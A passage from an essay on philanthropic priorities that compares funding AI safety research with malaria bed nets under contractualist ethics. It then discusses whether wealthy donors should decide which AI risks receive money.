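|---|---|---|
| People who benefit | 8 billion | 1.2 million |
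| Each person's added chance of survival | 5.8 in a million | 910 in a million |
| Lives saved in expectation | 46,400 | 1,090 |

The career saves over 40 times as many lives in expectation as the nets, so it ranks higher if benefits are added up. The nets rank higher if individuals are compared, because each net user gains more than 150 times as much as each person the career protects.

### Replies to the individual comparison

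Comparing chances in this way also counts against nets. Suppose the $6 million could instead pay for 60 operations at $100,000 each, for people who would otherwise die. Each patient's chance of survival would rise about a thousand times as much as a net user's, so by this comparison the donor would have to save the 60 patients and let about 1,090 people die of malaria. Few people who find nets more compelling than AI safety would accept that.

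A contractualist can avoid this result by considering who will actually die rather than each person's chances beforehand. If 1.2 million people go without nets, roughly 1,090 more of them will die, and each of those people has a full claim to life even though nobody knows their names yet. AI risk is different because either everyone dies or nobody does. Curran argues that the philanthropist can't tell the ten patients that he expects 50 others to die if he helps them, since he is almost certain that nobody else will die. This version of contractualism makes the claims for nets strong but leaves those for AI research tiny.

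Curran considers giving catastrophe more weight by treating all claims against death as equally serious and allowing for probability only after adding them up. She rejects this because it would forbid a new flight path that saves many people time but carries a tiny risk of a plane falling on one islander. She also recognises that her argument might discredit the theories she starts from, because they would seem to rule out much ordinary preparation for natural disasters. She thinks a plausible moral theory should at least permit such preparation. Some philosophers who limit aggregation think better versions of their view are compatible with work on existential risk.

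Another reply is that people alive now are themselves in great danger. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, each living person faces about 110 times the risk that a bed net removes. Curran answers that the strength of a person's claim to help depends on how much an intervention lowers their risk, and one grant lowers it very little whether it starts high or low. She allows that people who face a large risk might deserve some extra weight.

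Her answer works for a single grant but less well for a whole field. More money for nets mostly reaches new people, each of whom gains about 910 chances in a million, whereas more money for safety adds to the protection of the same 8 billion people. Some families do benefit repeatedly from nets, because they get new ones for decades. By Sempere's guess, the AI safety community's work so far has given each living person between 100 and 20,000 extra chances in a million. If the figure is above about 900, each person has a stronger claim to the field's existence than a net user has to a net. Contractualists usually assess general principles instead of single acts, so they have some reason to judge the field as a whole.

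### Who decides

Even a donor with the right ranking may lack the standing to impose it. Everyone bears the risks from AI, but a small number of wealthy people and their advisers decide which of those risks philanthropy will address. Loi and colleagues object to the influence this gives them. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich then became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that a funder had access, but Loi and colleagues don't report what Katz advised or whether his advice changed anything.

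*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that when wealthy groups in the global North treat extinction as the most important risk, they can overlook harm in poorer countries, such as the political misinformation that Kenya suffered even before language models. Few of the people who live with these harms help choose the grants.

Defenders of private funding can point out that donors don't make the law. A senator can ignore an adviser, and anyone may dispute a published paper. The objection would also apply to any foundation that pays for advocacy, including advocacy for digital rights. These answers are more convincing for open research than for the 2017 grant to OpenAI, which may have changed everyone's risk without anyone else having a say.

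Donors can also argue that someone has to correct the priorities of governments and companies. AI companies expose the whole world to risk without its consent, and governments may leave the cost of safety to one another, as Chevalier warned. Elections exclude foreigners as well as animals and future people. These arguments justify spending private money on neglected risks, but they don't justify letting donors alone decide which risks are neglected. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and about as serious if they happened. A fund that followed their views would probably give present harms a larger share of its money.

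Donors could give the public a say without asking it to estimate microdooms. AlgorithmWatch already develops rights impact assessments that draw on diverse views and include the limits of their methods. A fund could go further and let a panel of ordinary people from several countries set the value weights, while specialists estimate how well each project works. In the toy ranking, the panel would decide whether the money goes to AI research or pathogen screening by setting the weight on future lives. The fund would still control who sits on the panel and which projects are on the list, and an audit left off the list would get no money.
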